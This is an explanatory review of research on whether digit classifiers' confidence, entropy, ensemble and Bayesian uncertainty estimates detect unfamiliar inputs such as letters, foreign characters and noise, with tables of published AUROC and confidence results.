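# Do neural network uncertainty estimates detect unfamiliar inputs? Evidence from digit classifiers

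## What a digit classifier reports and how unfamiliar inputs are tested

A digit classifier is a neural network that identifies a small image of a handwritten digit as one of the digits 0 to 9. Much of the research on these networks uses MNIST, a public collection of digit images on which good classifiers make very few mistakes. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a number that should indicate when the answer is likely to be wrong. Since about 2016, researchers have also tried to use these numbers to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. Ordinary test digits are called in-distribution.

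A digit classifier has ten outputs, one for each digit, and none for inputs that aren't digits. The ten probabilities must sum to one, so when the classifier receives a handwritten K, it still assigns all the probability to digits. Only the way the probability is spread can warn a user that something is wrong. A probability of about 10% for each digit would be a warning, but if the classifier assigns 98% to 4, the output looks like the output for a real 4.

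### From raw scores to confidence and entropy

The last layer of the network computes ten raw scores, the logits z₀ to z₉. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

Confidence is the largest of the ten, max pₖ, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability. It cannot fall below 0.1, the value it takes when all ten digits are equal. Predictive entropy measures the spread of the whole set:

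H(p) = −(p₀ ln p₀ + p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₉ ln p₉)

The entropy of the predicted probabilities is zero when one digit has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln 10 or about 2.30 nats, when all ten digits are equally probable. A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms.

Two predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. A network that splits its probability evenly between 4 and 9 has a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. If it gives 0.5 to the 4 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine digits, the confidence is still 0.5 but the entropy is 1.79. As warning signals, though, confidence and entropy behave much alike. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed confidence as a simple detector of OOD inputs. They also tried the divergence of the probabilities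 from a uniform distribution, which is closely related to entropy, and got very similar detection results.

An even spread is rare in practice, and Hendrycks and Gimpel trace this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 2, the leading digit gets 45%. It gets 94% if its logit is 5 and 99% if it is 7. Adding the same amount to all ten logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels, so only the differences between logits matter. A K that matches every digit badly, with a logit of −15 for the 4 and −20 for the rest, gets the same 94% as an image with a logit of 5 for the 4 and 0 for the rest.

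Training also encourages high confidence. The usual loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct digit. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower this loss by raising the network's confidence. The loss has no term for images that are not digits.

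### The test images

In the basic experiment, researchers train a network on MNIST and then give it images of something else. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, all greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, half from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students. No writer contributed to both the training and test sets, so even the ordinary test digits are in unfamiliar handwriting. Networks still classify them with few errors. Among the results listed, a network from 1998 misclassified 0.95% of the test digits, and a later committee of 35 networks misclassified 0.23%.

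Five kinds of image commonly stand in for the unfamiliar:

- notMNIST consists of letters from A to J in computer typefaces; Park, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling-based Bayesian Inference with gradient uncertainty*, put its size at 19,000 hand-cleaned images and 500,000 uncleaned ones.
- Omniglot holds handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, say they collected to study how people and machines learn a new concept from a single example.
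- The EMNIST letters come from the same American archive of handwriting as MNIST, and Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017), in *EMNIST*, converted them to MNIST's format and merged upper and lower case into 26 classes.
- Fashion-MNIST, which *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced as a drop-in replacement for the digits, has 70,000 grey images of fashion products in ten categories.
- Noise images consist of random pixels: Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, drew each value either uniformly between 0 and 1 or from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, cut off at 0 and 1.

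All of these are new-class inputs, meaning that their true class is not among the ten labels. A covariate shift instead changes the image but not its correct label, as when someone tilts a 7 by twenty degrees. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, using "semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes, and counts a change from handwritten to typed characters as a covariate shift. The distinction matters for judging the output because the network can still label a tilted 7 correctly, and high confidence in a correct answer is not a fault. No label is correct for an input such as a K, and researchers disagree about what the ten probabilities should be in that case.

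New-class inputs also differ in how close they are to the training data. Li and colleagues call OOD inputs near if they resemble the training data in some way and far if they are more distinct. Handwritten letters are near to handwritten digits, while shoes and random pixels are far from them. There is no agreed boundary between near and far. Some letters look almost identical to digits. Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers on letters and digits together and found that lowercase L, lowercase I and the digit 1 accounted for a significant share of the errors. Since even classifiers trained on all three confuse them, a digit network should not be expected to flag every lowercase L.

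These image sets differ from MNIST in more than the class of character. notMNIST contains typed letters, so its images differ from handwritten digits in two ways. EMNIST's conversion enlarges each character to fill as much of the 28 by 28 pixel frame as possible, whereas MNIST's creators first fitted each digit into a 20 by 20 box. *Contrastive-to-Self-Supervised* (2026) reports that Omniglot has 1,623 different characters with 20 drawings of each, and that the originals measure 105 by 105 pixels. Experimenters have to shrink them before a digit network can process them. A detector could therefore separate letters from digits partly by size or stroke width, so a good score does not prove that it responds to the unfamiliar class.

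### Calibration, ranking and false acceptance

Three measures recur in the experiments, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

Calibration compares stated confidence with the share of predictions that are right. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level p:

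P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p

The expected calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. For example, suppose one bin holds 900 digits with an average confidence of 0.99, and the classifier gets 97% of them right. Another bin holds 100 digits with an average confidence of 0.70, and it gets 60% right. The error is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028.

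A classifier's calibration depends on the inputs it receives. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of 100 digits and names 90 of them correctly. It is perfectly calibrated on those digits. If we add 100 letters that also get 0.9, the unchanged network is right on only 90 of 200 images, or 45%. Guo and colleagues state that their methods for repairing calibration assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, so a repair made on digits may not work on letters.

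The second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a score ranks a random OOD input as more uncertain than a random in-distribution one. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values. A score that ranks at random gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. For example, suppose three digits have confidences of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, and three letters have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. The digit has the higher confidence in eight of the nine possible digit-letter pairs, the exception being the digit at 0.90 and the letter at 0.95, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%.

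If the digits instead have 0.9999, 0.9997 and 0.9990, and the letters 0.9995, 0.9980 and 0.9960, the order is the same, so the AUROC is still 89%, although every letter now gets more than 99.5%. A high AUROC means that digits tend to get more confidence than letters, but the confidence on letters can still be high. A user who reads 99.6% as near-certainty will therefore be badly misled by such a network, despite its respectable AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel rate an AUROC above 90% as excellent and one from 50% to 60% as a fail, on a rough scale that they call debatable.

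Rejecting letters requires a threshold. The third measure, the false-positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as digits when the threshold lets through 95% of the real digits. If 950 of 1,000 digits have a confidence above 0.93, and 300 of 1,000 letters do too, the rate is 30%. A lower rate is better. Liang and colleagues used this definition in 2017, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses it.

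A detector can have a good AUROC but a very high false-positive rate at a given threshold. Liang and colleagues report an example from a network that sorts colour photographs into 100 classes. With plain confidence as the score, the AUROC against uniform noise was 84.1%, "good" on the scale above, yet at the 95% threshold the detector accepted 98.2% of the noise images. This can happen if most of the noise images score just above the lowest 5% of the photographs but below most of the rest. The ranking is then mostly right, but the threshold is too low to reject the noise.

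Neither AUROC nor the false-positive rate depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are, which makes results easier to compare but harder to apply in practice. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of digits and wrongly accepts 10% of letters, which is an excellent false-positive rate. Given 1,000 digits and 10 letters, it flags 50 digits and 9 letters, so about 85% of its alarms are false.

### Splitting the entropy in two

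A single network gives one set of probabilities for each image, and the entropy of those probabilities can be high for more than one reason. Even a careful reader can't be sure whether a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 is one or the other. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty, which more training data would not resolve, aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data would reduce it.

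Telling them apart requires several predictions for the same image. One way to get these is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights. Bayesian methods instead start with a prior distribution over the network's weights and update it on the training data to get the posterior. They then average the predictions of networks drawn from the posterior. Computing the exact average is infeasible for neural networks, so Park and colleagues, for instance, approximated it with 60 samples and computed the entropy of the averaged prediction.

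For M predictions p₁ to p_M with average p̄, that entropy splits exactly into two terms:

H(p̄) = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M + I

The first term is the expected entropy, the average entropy of the individual predictions, and researchers commonly treat it as the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is zero when all the predictions agree, so it is always zero with one network. It grows as the predictions diverge but cannot exceed ln M.

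Two models and two classes, 1 and 7, are enough to see the split at work:

| Input | Model A (1, 7) | Model B (1, 7) | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous digit | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar shape | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Letter that resembles a 1 | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

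The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) for both the ambiguous digit and the unfamiliar shape, so their predictive entropy is the same. Mutual information is higher for the unfamiliar shape, because each model is nearly certain of a different digit. This is why disagreement is worth measuring, but it helps only if the models disagree on unfamiliar inputs. They agree on the letter in the last row, so both entropy and mutual information are as low as for a clear digit. That is reasonable for a lowercase L drawn as a single stroke, since the image might well be a 1. But a K would produce the same values if both models happened to give 99% to the same digit.

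## An ordinary digit classifier shown letters, foreign characters and noise

The simplest way to test a digit classifier's confidence is to train it as usual, with no extra help for recognising unfamiliar images, and then show it images that are not digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this in 2016 with a network of three fully connected layers, each 256 units wide, that misclassified 1.69% of the MNIST test digits. They showed it Omniglot characters, notMNIST letters, greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, and Gaussian and uniform noise.

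The table shows how well confidence separated each kind of image from the test digits, and the average confidence. The last column comes from a second network of the same size, trained alongside a detector that reconstructs the image. The figures here are for plain confidence.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC (%) | Mean confidence (%) | AUROC, second network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot characters | 96 | 86 | 95 |
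| notMNIST letters | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 95 | 87 | 98 |
| Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 | 88 |
| Uniform noise | 99 | 83 | 99 |
| All five together | 91 | 89 | not reported |

The AUROCs are good or excellent on the rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel propose, and the second network's are all within three points of the first's. The mean confidences look much worse, at 91% for Gaussian noise and 92% for typeface letters. A mean of 92% is 8 points short of 100%, and each letter with a confidence of 50% or less falls short by at least 50 points, so at most 16% of the letters can have a confidence that low. A user who rejected every image below 50% would therefore still accept about 84% of the letters or more.

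Both sets of numbers can be right because confidence is even higher on real digits. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a different MNIST network and measured a mean confidence of 99.1% on test digits. If Hendrycks and Gimpel's network was similar, it assigned about 1% of the probability to the other nine digits when the image was a digit, and about 9% when it was Gaussian noise. That ninefold difference is easy to detect by ranking images by confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that a prediction's probability is misleading in isolation but often useful when compared with the network's usual confidence on correctly classified examples.

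Even with that comparison, a relatively low confidence is ambiguous. The digits the network misread had a mean confidence of 86%, the same as the Omniglot characters. Confidence separated misread digits from correctly read ones with an AUROC of 97%, so it is useful for detecting errors, but a user can't tell from it whether the image is a badly written 5 or not a digit at all.

Confidence also varies considerably between networks. Hein and colleagues used a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, and trained it with a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence. Its error on test digits was 0.51%. Its mean confidence on grey CIFAR-10 photographs was only 49%, against 87% in the earlier experiment, while the AUROC rose by less than five points, to 99.6%. Its mean confidence on noise was 46%, although these noise images were blurred and so not strictly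 comparable. The 91% for Gaussian noise comes from one network and one kind of noise, so it should not be quoted as typical of digit classifiers. The convolutional network was much more confident on handwritten letters from EMNIST, with a mean of 82%, and its AUROC on them was 88.3%.

### Entropy and gradients in place of confidence

Confidence uses only the largest of the ten probabilities, so a score that uses more information might do better. In *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) compared confidence with entropy and with scores from inside the network. They took both digits and letters from the EMNIST collection, which avoids some of the differences in how image sets are prepared. They trained ten convolutional networks on 60,000 digits each, with a new random data split and new starting weights for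 each network, and tested them on 200,000 other digits and 20,000 letters.

Oberdiek and colleagues compute their gradient scores by treating the predicted digit as correct and measuring how strongly a training step would then change the weights. They interpret a large gradient as uncertainty, because the network would need a lot of retraining to fit its own prediction. The AUROCs below are percentages averaged over the ten networks, and they always use correctly classified digits as the comparison.

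| Images | Confidence | Entropy | Size of the gradient (Euclidean norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified digits | 97.82 | 97.74 | 97.78 |
| EMNIST letters | 87.62 | 88.44 | 87.27 |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.13 | 99.42 | 98.34 |
| Uniform noise | 92.95 | 93.52 | 91.05 |

Entropy beat confidence by less than a percentage point on letters, and the gradient did slightly worse than confidence. A regression combining entropy with gradient measures from every layer reached 89.34% on letters, still a small gain for the extra work.

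The gradient adds so little partly because it depends on the same probabilities as the confidence score. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is pₖ for the nine digits the network did not predict, and pₖ − 1 for the one it did. If the predicted digit has a probability of 0.999, none of these ten derivatives is larger than 0.001 in size. Backpropagation multiplies them back through the layers to get the weight gradients, so those gradients also tend to be small when confidence is high. A letter that the network confidently labels as a 4 will therefore usually score like an ordinary digit on both measures.

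The ten networks also differed from one another much more on noise than on letters. The paper's standard errors imply that the AUROC of confidence had a standard deviation between networks of about 0.6 points on letters and about 5.9 on uniform noise, so one network's result on noise is weak evidence about another's. Hendrycks and Gimpel found uniform noise much easier to detect than Gaussian noise, but Oberdiek and colleagues' networks detected the two almost equally well, at 93.87% for uniform noise and 94.49% for Gaussian noise.

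### Typeface letters and handwritten characters

The typeface letters of notMNIST were the hardest images to detect as unfamiliar in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment. This seems odd, since Omniglot characters are handwritten like the digits, and one might expect printed letters to stand out more. Oberdiek and colleagues found the same order with a smaller gap. In their results, confidence had an AUROC of 95.24% on notMNIST and 97.84% on Omniglot. Hendrycks and Gimpel do not explain the difference.

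The background of the images may be one factor. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of standard tests for OOD detectors, lists notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST as near to MNIST because they share a similar background style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) groups them the same way and places photographs and textures further away. But a similar background can't be the whole explanation, because Hein and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 97.2% on Fashion-MNIST and only 88.3% on handwritten letters. Neither benchmark includes Omniglot in its tests for MNIST.

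Researchers disagree on how typeface letters differ from digits. *OpenOOD* defines near images as differing from the training data only in their classes, which would make a change from handwriting to type irrelevant. Li and colleagues count that change as a covariate shift.

Handwriting does not make a character easy to detect, either. EMNIST letters are handwritten, and at 87.62% they were harder for Oberdiek and colleagues' networks to detect than notMNIST or Omniglot. EMNIST and notMNIST, the two harder sets, consist of Latin letters, whereas Omniglot draws on 50 alphabets. Latin letters may be closer in shape to the digits, which would fit the confusion between 1, I and L described earlier. However, none of these experiments isolates the effect of handwriting. That would require testing the same network on the same letters in handwriting and in type, with the same size and stroke width.

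### What a threshold lets through

In Hein and colleagues' experiment, a threshold that accepted 95% of the digits also accepted 37.4% of the EMNIST letters, 12.1% of the Fashion-MNIST images and 0.3% of the grey photographs.

An obvious remedy is to raise the threshold and accept fewer digits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*. They trained a standard convolutional network on MNIST, then gave it a mixture of 24% MNIST digits and 76% Omniglot characters (31,460 characters), having removed those that even a person would take for digits. They raised the threshold step by step and recorded the error rate among the images that the network still classified, counting every Omniglot character as an error.

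On digits alone, one confidence threshold kept about 90% of the images and left no errors. On the mixture, the error fell only to 6.1%, though Wang and colleagues had expected it to fall towards zero. At the highest possible threshold, a confidence of 1 to within the computer's precision, 5,644 images passed, including 343 Omniglot characters.

Rounding rules out a higher threshold. In single-precision arithmetic, which is common for neural networks, the highest probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit is about 20 above each of the others. An image with a lead of 20 and one with a lead of 40 therefore get the same confidence. Their logits still differ, so a score based on logits could in principle distinguish the two images.

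The ranking is better than this result may suggest. The 343 accepted characters were only 1.1% of all the characters in the mixture, while the other 5,301 accepted images were digits, about 53% of the digits tested. A digit was therefore nearly fifty times as likely as a foreign character to reach the top score. The 6.1% error also depends on the mixture, in which three out of four images were not digits, and it would be lower if such images were rarer. Still, a user of this network could discard almost half of the digits and still accept some foreign characters. These errors are hard to attribute to characters that look like digits to a person, because the most digit-like ones had already been removed.

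Wang and colleagues also tried another classifier on the same mixture. They trained one generative model per digit, a network that produces new images of that digit. To classify an image, they searched for the closest match that any of the ten models could produce, and used the distance to that match as the measure of confidence. With this score, the error did fall to zero as they tightened the threshold. The best version classified 98.35% of ordinary test digits correctly, less than the convolutional network did. The pixels of the Omniglot images therefore contained enough information to distinguish them from a selection of digits, but the convolutional network's ten probabilities did not reflect it.

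### Images evolved to raise confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that would make a digit classifier as confident as possible, whereas the letters and noise images above were not selected for confidence. The classifier was a version of LeNet, a well-known convolutional network, with an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST.

The search imitated evolution. It began with random pixels and kept, for each of the ten digits, the image to which the network had given the highest probability of being that digit. At each step it copied one of these images, changed some of the pixels at random and passed the copy through the network. If the copy scored higher for any digit than the image kept for that digit, it replaced that image. Within 50 generations every run had produced images for all ten digits that the network classified with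 at least 99.99% confidence but that looked like static to a person.

Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the search with an encoding that favours regular patterns over scattered pixels, hoping to get recognisable digits. The images now had strokes and symmetry but were still unrecognisable, and the classifier again labelled them with 99.99% confidence. Some had a feature of the digit they were labelled as. For example, images labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The search seems to have found the parts that distinguish one digit from the other nine, without the rest of the digit.

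Retraining the network on these images did not stop new ones from fooling it. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class for them, retrained the network, evolved new images against it and repeated the cycle for 15 rounds. By the end, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found new images that the network labeled with 99.99% confidence. Checking the images with a second digit network would have detected only some of them. When the researchers evolved images against one of two networks that differed only in their random starting weights, both networks gave 27.3% of the images the same label with at least 99% confidence.

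These images prove that unrecognisable inputs with near-certain labels exist and are easy to find by searching, but not how often they turn up without a search, for example among letters or ordinary noise. Hein and colleagues' network had a mean confidence of 46% on blurred noise, and confidence separated this noise from digits almost perfectly. They then adjusted each noise image in 200 small steps to raise the confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean confidence rose to 100% and the AUROC fell to 3.1%, so the altered noise nearly always ranked as more certain than a real digit. A user with no adversary may never meet such images, but anyone who relies on confidence to stop deliberate misuse should expect them.

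Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is that classifiers can be confident about unfamiliar images because of how they divide up the space of possible images. A digit classifier assigns every possible image to some digit, so the region it labels 4 can be far larger than the part that real 4s occupy. An image deep inside that region, far from the boundary with any other digit, can get high confidence even if it's nowhere near a real 4. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation, using a drawing of squares and circles on either side of a line. They admit that a two-dimensional picture doesn't obviously carry over to images with hundreds of pixels, but they think their Omniglot result suggests that it does. Hein and colleagues have since proved that, for a common family of networks, confidence can come arbitrarily close to 100% far from the training data.

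### Confidence as a baseline in later work

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) tries to explain why confidence detects unfamiliar images better than the two-dimensional picture suggests, as the AUROCs above show. It confirms that confidence is unreliable in low dimensions, where points far from the training data fall into regions of high confidence. But it argues that deeper networks trained on more complex tasks have built-in tendencies to make less certain predictions for images outside the training distribution, even though ordinary training doesn't require this. The argument does not cover images optimised to mislead the network.

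*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) similarly reports that softmax confidence does reasonably well, with the further condition that the data have little aleatoric uncertainty. MNIST mostly meets that condition, since few of its digits are ambiguous. The review recommends caution in real applications and supports softmax confidence only for uses where reliability and risk are not a high concern.

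Researchers have since moved from digits to large collections of colour photographs and proposed many scores more elaborate than plain confidence. Li and colleagues wrote in 2025 that simple scores of that kind are still "highly competitive" and tend to match the best results, even on more sophisticated benchmarks.

That result is relative to other detectors, and the absolute error rates are much less reassuring. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, confidence, entropy and two scores computed directly from the logits accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images. On photographs of striped textures, the models' uncertainty was indistinguishable from their uncertainty on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and detection was close to chance.

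## Ensembles, dropout and variational networks shown typeface letters

A single network is less confident about most letters than about most digits, but it still labels many letters with near certainty. Researchers have tried to improve on this by averaging many predictions for each image. If the predictions for a letter differ, the averaged probabilities are more spread out, so confidence falls and entropy rises. The best-known ways to get these predictions are deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and variational networks. In the late 2010s, researchers often compared these methods by training on MNIST and testing on the typeface letters of notMNIST.

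### How to get many predictions for one image

A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods. All M networks have the same architecture and the same training images, but each starts from different random weights and goes through the images in a different random order. To classify an image, a user runs every network and averages the probabilities:

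p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend an ensemble of five networks. Giving each network its own random resample of the training set made their results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, so each network learns from less data.

Their recipe has an optional step, adversarial training. For each training digit, they work out whether lightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, shift every pixel slightly in that direction, and train on the altered image with its original label. This makes the predictions change more smoothly around the training digits.

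The networks should agree on ordinary digits because training pushes them all towards the same correct labels. Training doesn't determine their answers to letters, so those answers may depend on the random start. Suppose that, for one letter, three networks predict 4 and two predict 9, each with near certainty. Their average gives 60% to the 4 and 40% to the 9, with an entropy of 0.67. With five fully certain networks, the entropy cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61, even if each predicts a different digit. Getting closer to the maximum of 2.30 requires more networks or less certain ones.

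The networks may also agree on an unfamiliar image, as two networks did on some of Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images. Averaging their predictions does not lower the confidence for such images.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Normally, all the units are on when the trained network classifies an image. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to keep switching units off during classification too, which gives a slightly different network on every pass. A user passes the same image through the network many times and averages the results.

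Dropout passes are much more alike than the members of an ensemble because they all use the same set of weights. If dropout switches off 10% of the units, any given unit has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of being on in both of two passes. Two passes may therefore give a letter the same wrong label where two separately trained networks would not.

A variational network replaces each fixed weight with a distribution. In the simplest version, every weight has a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and training adjusts both. The aim is to bring the fitted distribution, q, as close as possible to the posterior, which is too complex to compute. Training does this by maximising

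E_q[ln p(training labels | weights)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term measures how well, on average, weights drawn from q fit the training digits. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior and stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero. To classify an image, a user draws weights from q and runs the network, repeats this perhaps 100 times, and averages the probabilities.

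Treating the weights as independent keeps the calculation manageable but makes q a crude approximation. Louizos and Welling tried to improve it in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017). Their method multiplies the mean weights by random factors and shapes the distribution of those factors with a flexible transformation called a normalizing flow, so many weights can vary together.

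### Entropy on letters as the ensemble grows

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST and measured the entropy of the averaged prediction on test digits and on notMNIST letters. They compared ensembles of different sizes with Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 10%, using as many dropout passes as there were networks in the ensemble.

The ensemble and dropout both had low entropy on digits. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster with the number of networks than dropout's did with the number of passes. Adversarial training made the ensemble's entropy rise slightly faster still. Dropout's entropy stayed near zero for a group of letters, so its users would see near-certain predictions for images that are not digits.

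Some increase in entropy with ensemble size is mathematically necessary. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, so adding another network from the same training procedure cannot lower the expected entropy of the averaged prediction. The useful finding is that entropy rose a lot on letters but stayed low on digits. Entropy would also rise if the networks disagreed about every input, but then it would not help tell letters from digits.

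Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then mixed the digits with the letters and measured the accuracy of predictions above a given confidence, counting every letter as an error. If confidence were calibrated on this mixture, at least 90% of the images with a confidence of 0.9 or more would be labelled correctly. With dropout, accuracy was low even at high thresholds, because the network also labelled letters with high confidence. The ensembles were much more accurate. As in Wang and colleagues' test with Omniglot characters, the accuracies depend on the share of letters in the mixture, but both methods were tested on the same mixture.

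### Agreement on the letter I

Not every letter made the ensemble disagree. To find those that did, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added up the divergence of each network's prediction from the average:

KL(p₁ ‖ p̄) + KL(p₂ ‖ p̄) + … + KL(p_M ‖ p̄)

This sum is M times the mutual information, so both rank the letters in the same order. Agreement was highest for the letter I, which resembles a 1, and was also high for some versions of J. Disagreement was higher and confidence lower for letters that look unlike any MNIST digit.

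A confident answer of 1 is as reasonable for an I as for a lowercase L, since the image might well be a 1. But an ensemble that behaves this way detects unfamiliar shapes, so it will miss a new class whose shape is familiar. The result also makes a common assumption seem too strict. Louizos and Welling assume the ideal prediction for every notMNIST image is 10% for each digit, since none of the letters is a digit. By that standard, the confident answer of 1 for an I is among the ensemble's worst mistakes.

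### Entropy curves and a different ranking

Average entropy can be high even when a method labels some letters confidently, so Louizos and Welling plotted a cumulative curve for each method. The curve shows the share of letters whose predictions have entropy at or below each value. A curve closer to the bottom right of the plot is better, because it means fewer letters got low-entropy predictions.

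The networks were versions of LeNet trained on MNIST, with 100 samples drawn for each prediction where the method allowed it. The ordinary network was the most overconfident, with a median entropy of almost zero on the letters. Its accuracy did not reveal this problem, since it misclassified only 0.6% of the test digits. Monte Carlo dropout was less overconfident, and the new variational method was the least overconfident, with an error of 0.7% on digits.

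One of the variational networks was overconfident too. Its prior favoured weights near zero, and after training, 99.5% of the weights in one layer and more than 90% in two others could be removed. Louizos and Welling suspect that this left too little random variation in the network for its predictions to differ much between passes, even though the method is Bayesian.

In this experiment, unlike the earlier one, an ensemble of ten networks did not beat dropout. The two experiments differed in several ways besides the type of network, including the dropout rate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues switched off 10% of the units, whereas Louizos and Welling switched off 50%. Dropout adds random variation proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the dropout rate. This product is 0.09 at 10% and reaches its maximum, 0.25, at 50%. At the higher rate, the passes vary more and their average tends to be less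 confident.

This is an awkward property for a measure of uncertainty, since the user can choose the dropout rate without reference to the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the training data. When Louizos and Welling tried learning the rate from data on a small regression problem, the network became more overconfident.

Adversarial training may also have contributed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues changed each pixel by 1% of its range, while Louizos and Welling used a setting of 0.25, which is 25 times as much if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Training on digits altered this much, with their original labels, may make networks highly confident on inputs less like real digits, perhaps including some letters. Louizos and Welling suggest that ensembles are sensitive to this setting and to the number of networks, and that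 theirs needed more tuning.

Kristiadi, Däubener and Fischer (2019), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks*, found a clear advantage for dropout. They used a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units and plotted entropy curves for digits as well as letters. The curve for digits is a necessary check, because a network that gave 10% to every digit on every image would have a perfect curve for letters. They also reported mean confidence and AUROC:

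| Method | Mean confidence on digits (%) | Mean confidence on letters (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound density network | 97.8 | 43.0 | 99.3 |
| Multiplicative normalizing flows | 95.9 | 50.4 | 97.7 |
| Variational matrix Gaussian | 93.8 | 50.7 | 96.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.0 | 66.5 | 92.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 97.0 | 74.0 | 86.2 |
| Noisy K-FAC | 94.9 | 74.4 | 84.8 |

In a compound density network, small additional networks use each layer's input to compute the distribution from which that layer's weights are drawn. The spread of the weights can therefore differ from image to image, whereas an ordinary variational network uses the same distribution for all of them. Kristiadi and colleagues also tested Prior Networks, but they note that the comparison is unfair because Prior Networks train on extra images that are not digits.

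The variational matrix Gaussian and noisy K-FAC are both variational methods that use the same broad family of distributions for the weights. They differ mainly in how they fit the distribution, yet their AUROCs are almost 12 points apart. Knowing that a network is variational is therefore little help in predicting how it will respond to letters.

The table has no row for a single ordinary network, so it doesn't show how much the ensemble gained from averaging. The ensemble's AUROC of 86.2% is close to the 85% that Hendrycks and Gimpel found on notMNIST with one network, and well below the 95.24% that Oberdiek and colleagues found with single convolutional networks. The choice of network and training procedure can evidently matter as much as whether an ensemble is used.

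A smaller comparison by Park and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On notMNIST, they measured an average entropy of 0.665 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.107 for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the training steps and treats the weights it passes through as samples from the posterior. The Langevin network was nearly certain about letters even though it was the least accurate on digits, at 95.34% against 99.39% for dropout. Park and colleagues' own method collects sets of weights when the gradients from different training images point in different directions, which they take as a sign that training is near an optimum. Its average entropy on letters was 1.355, but they don't report the average for ordinary digits, so it is unclear how well its entropy would separate letters from digits.

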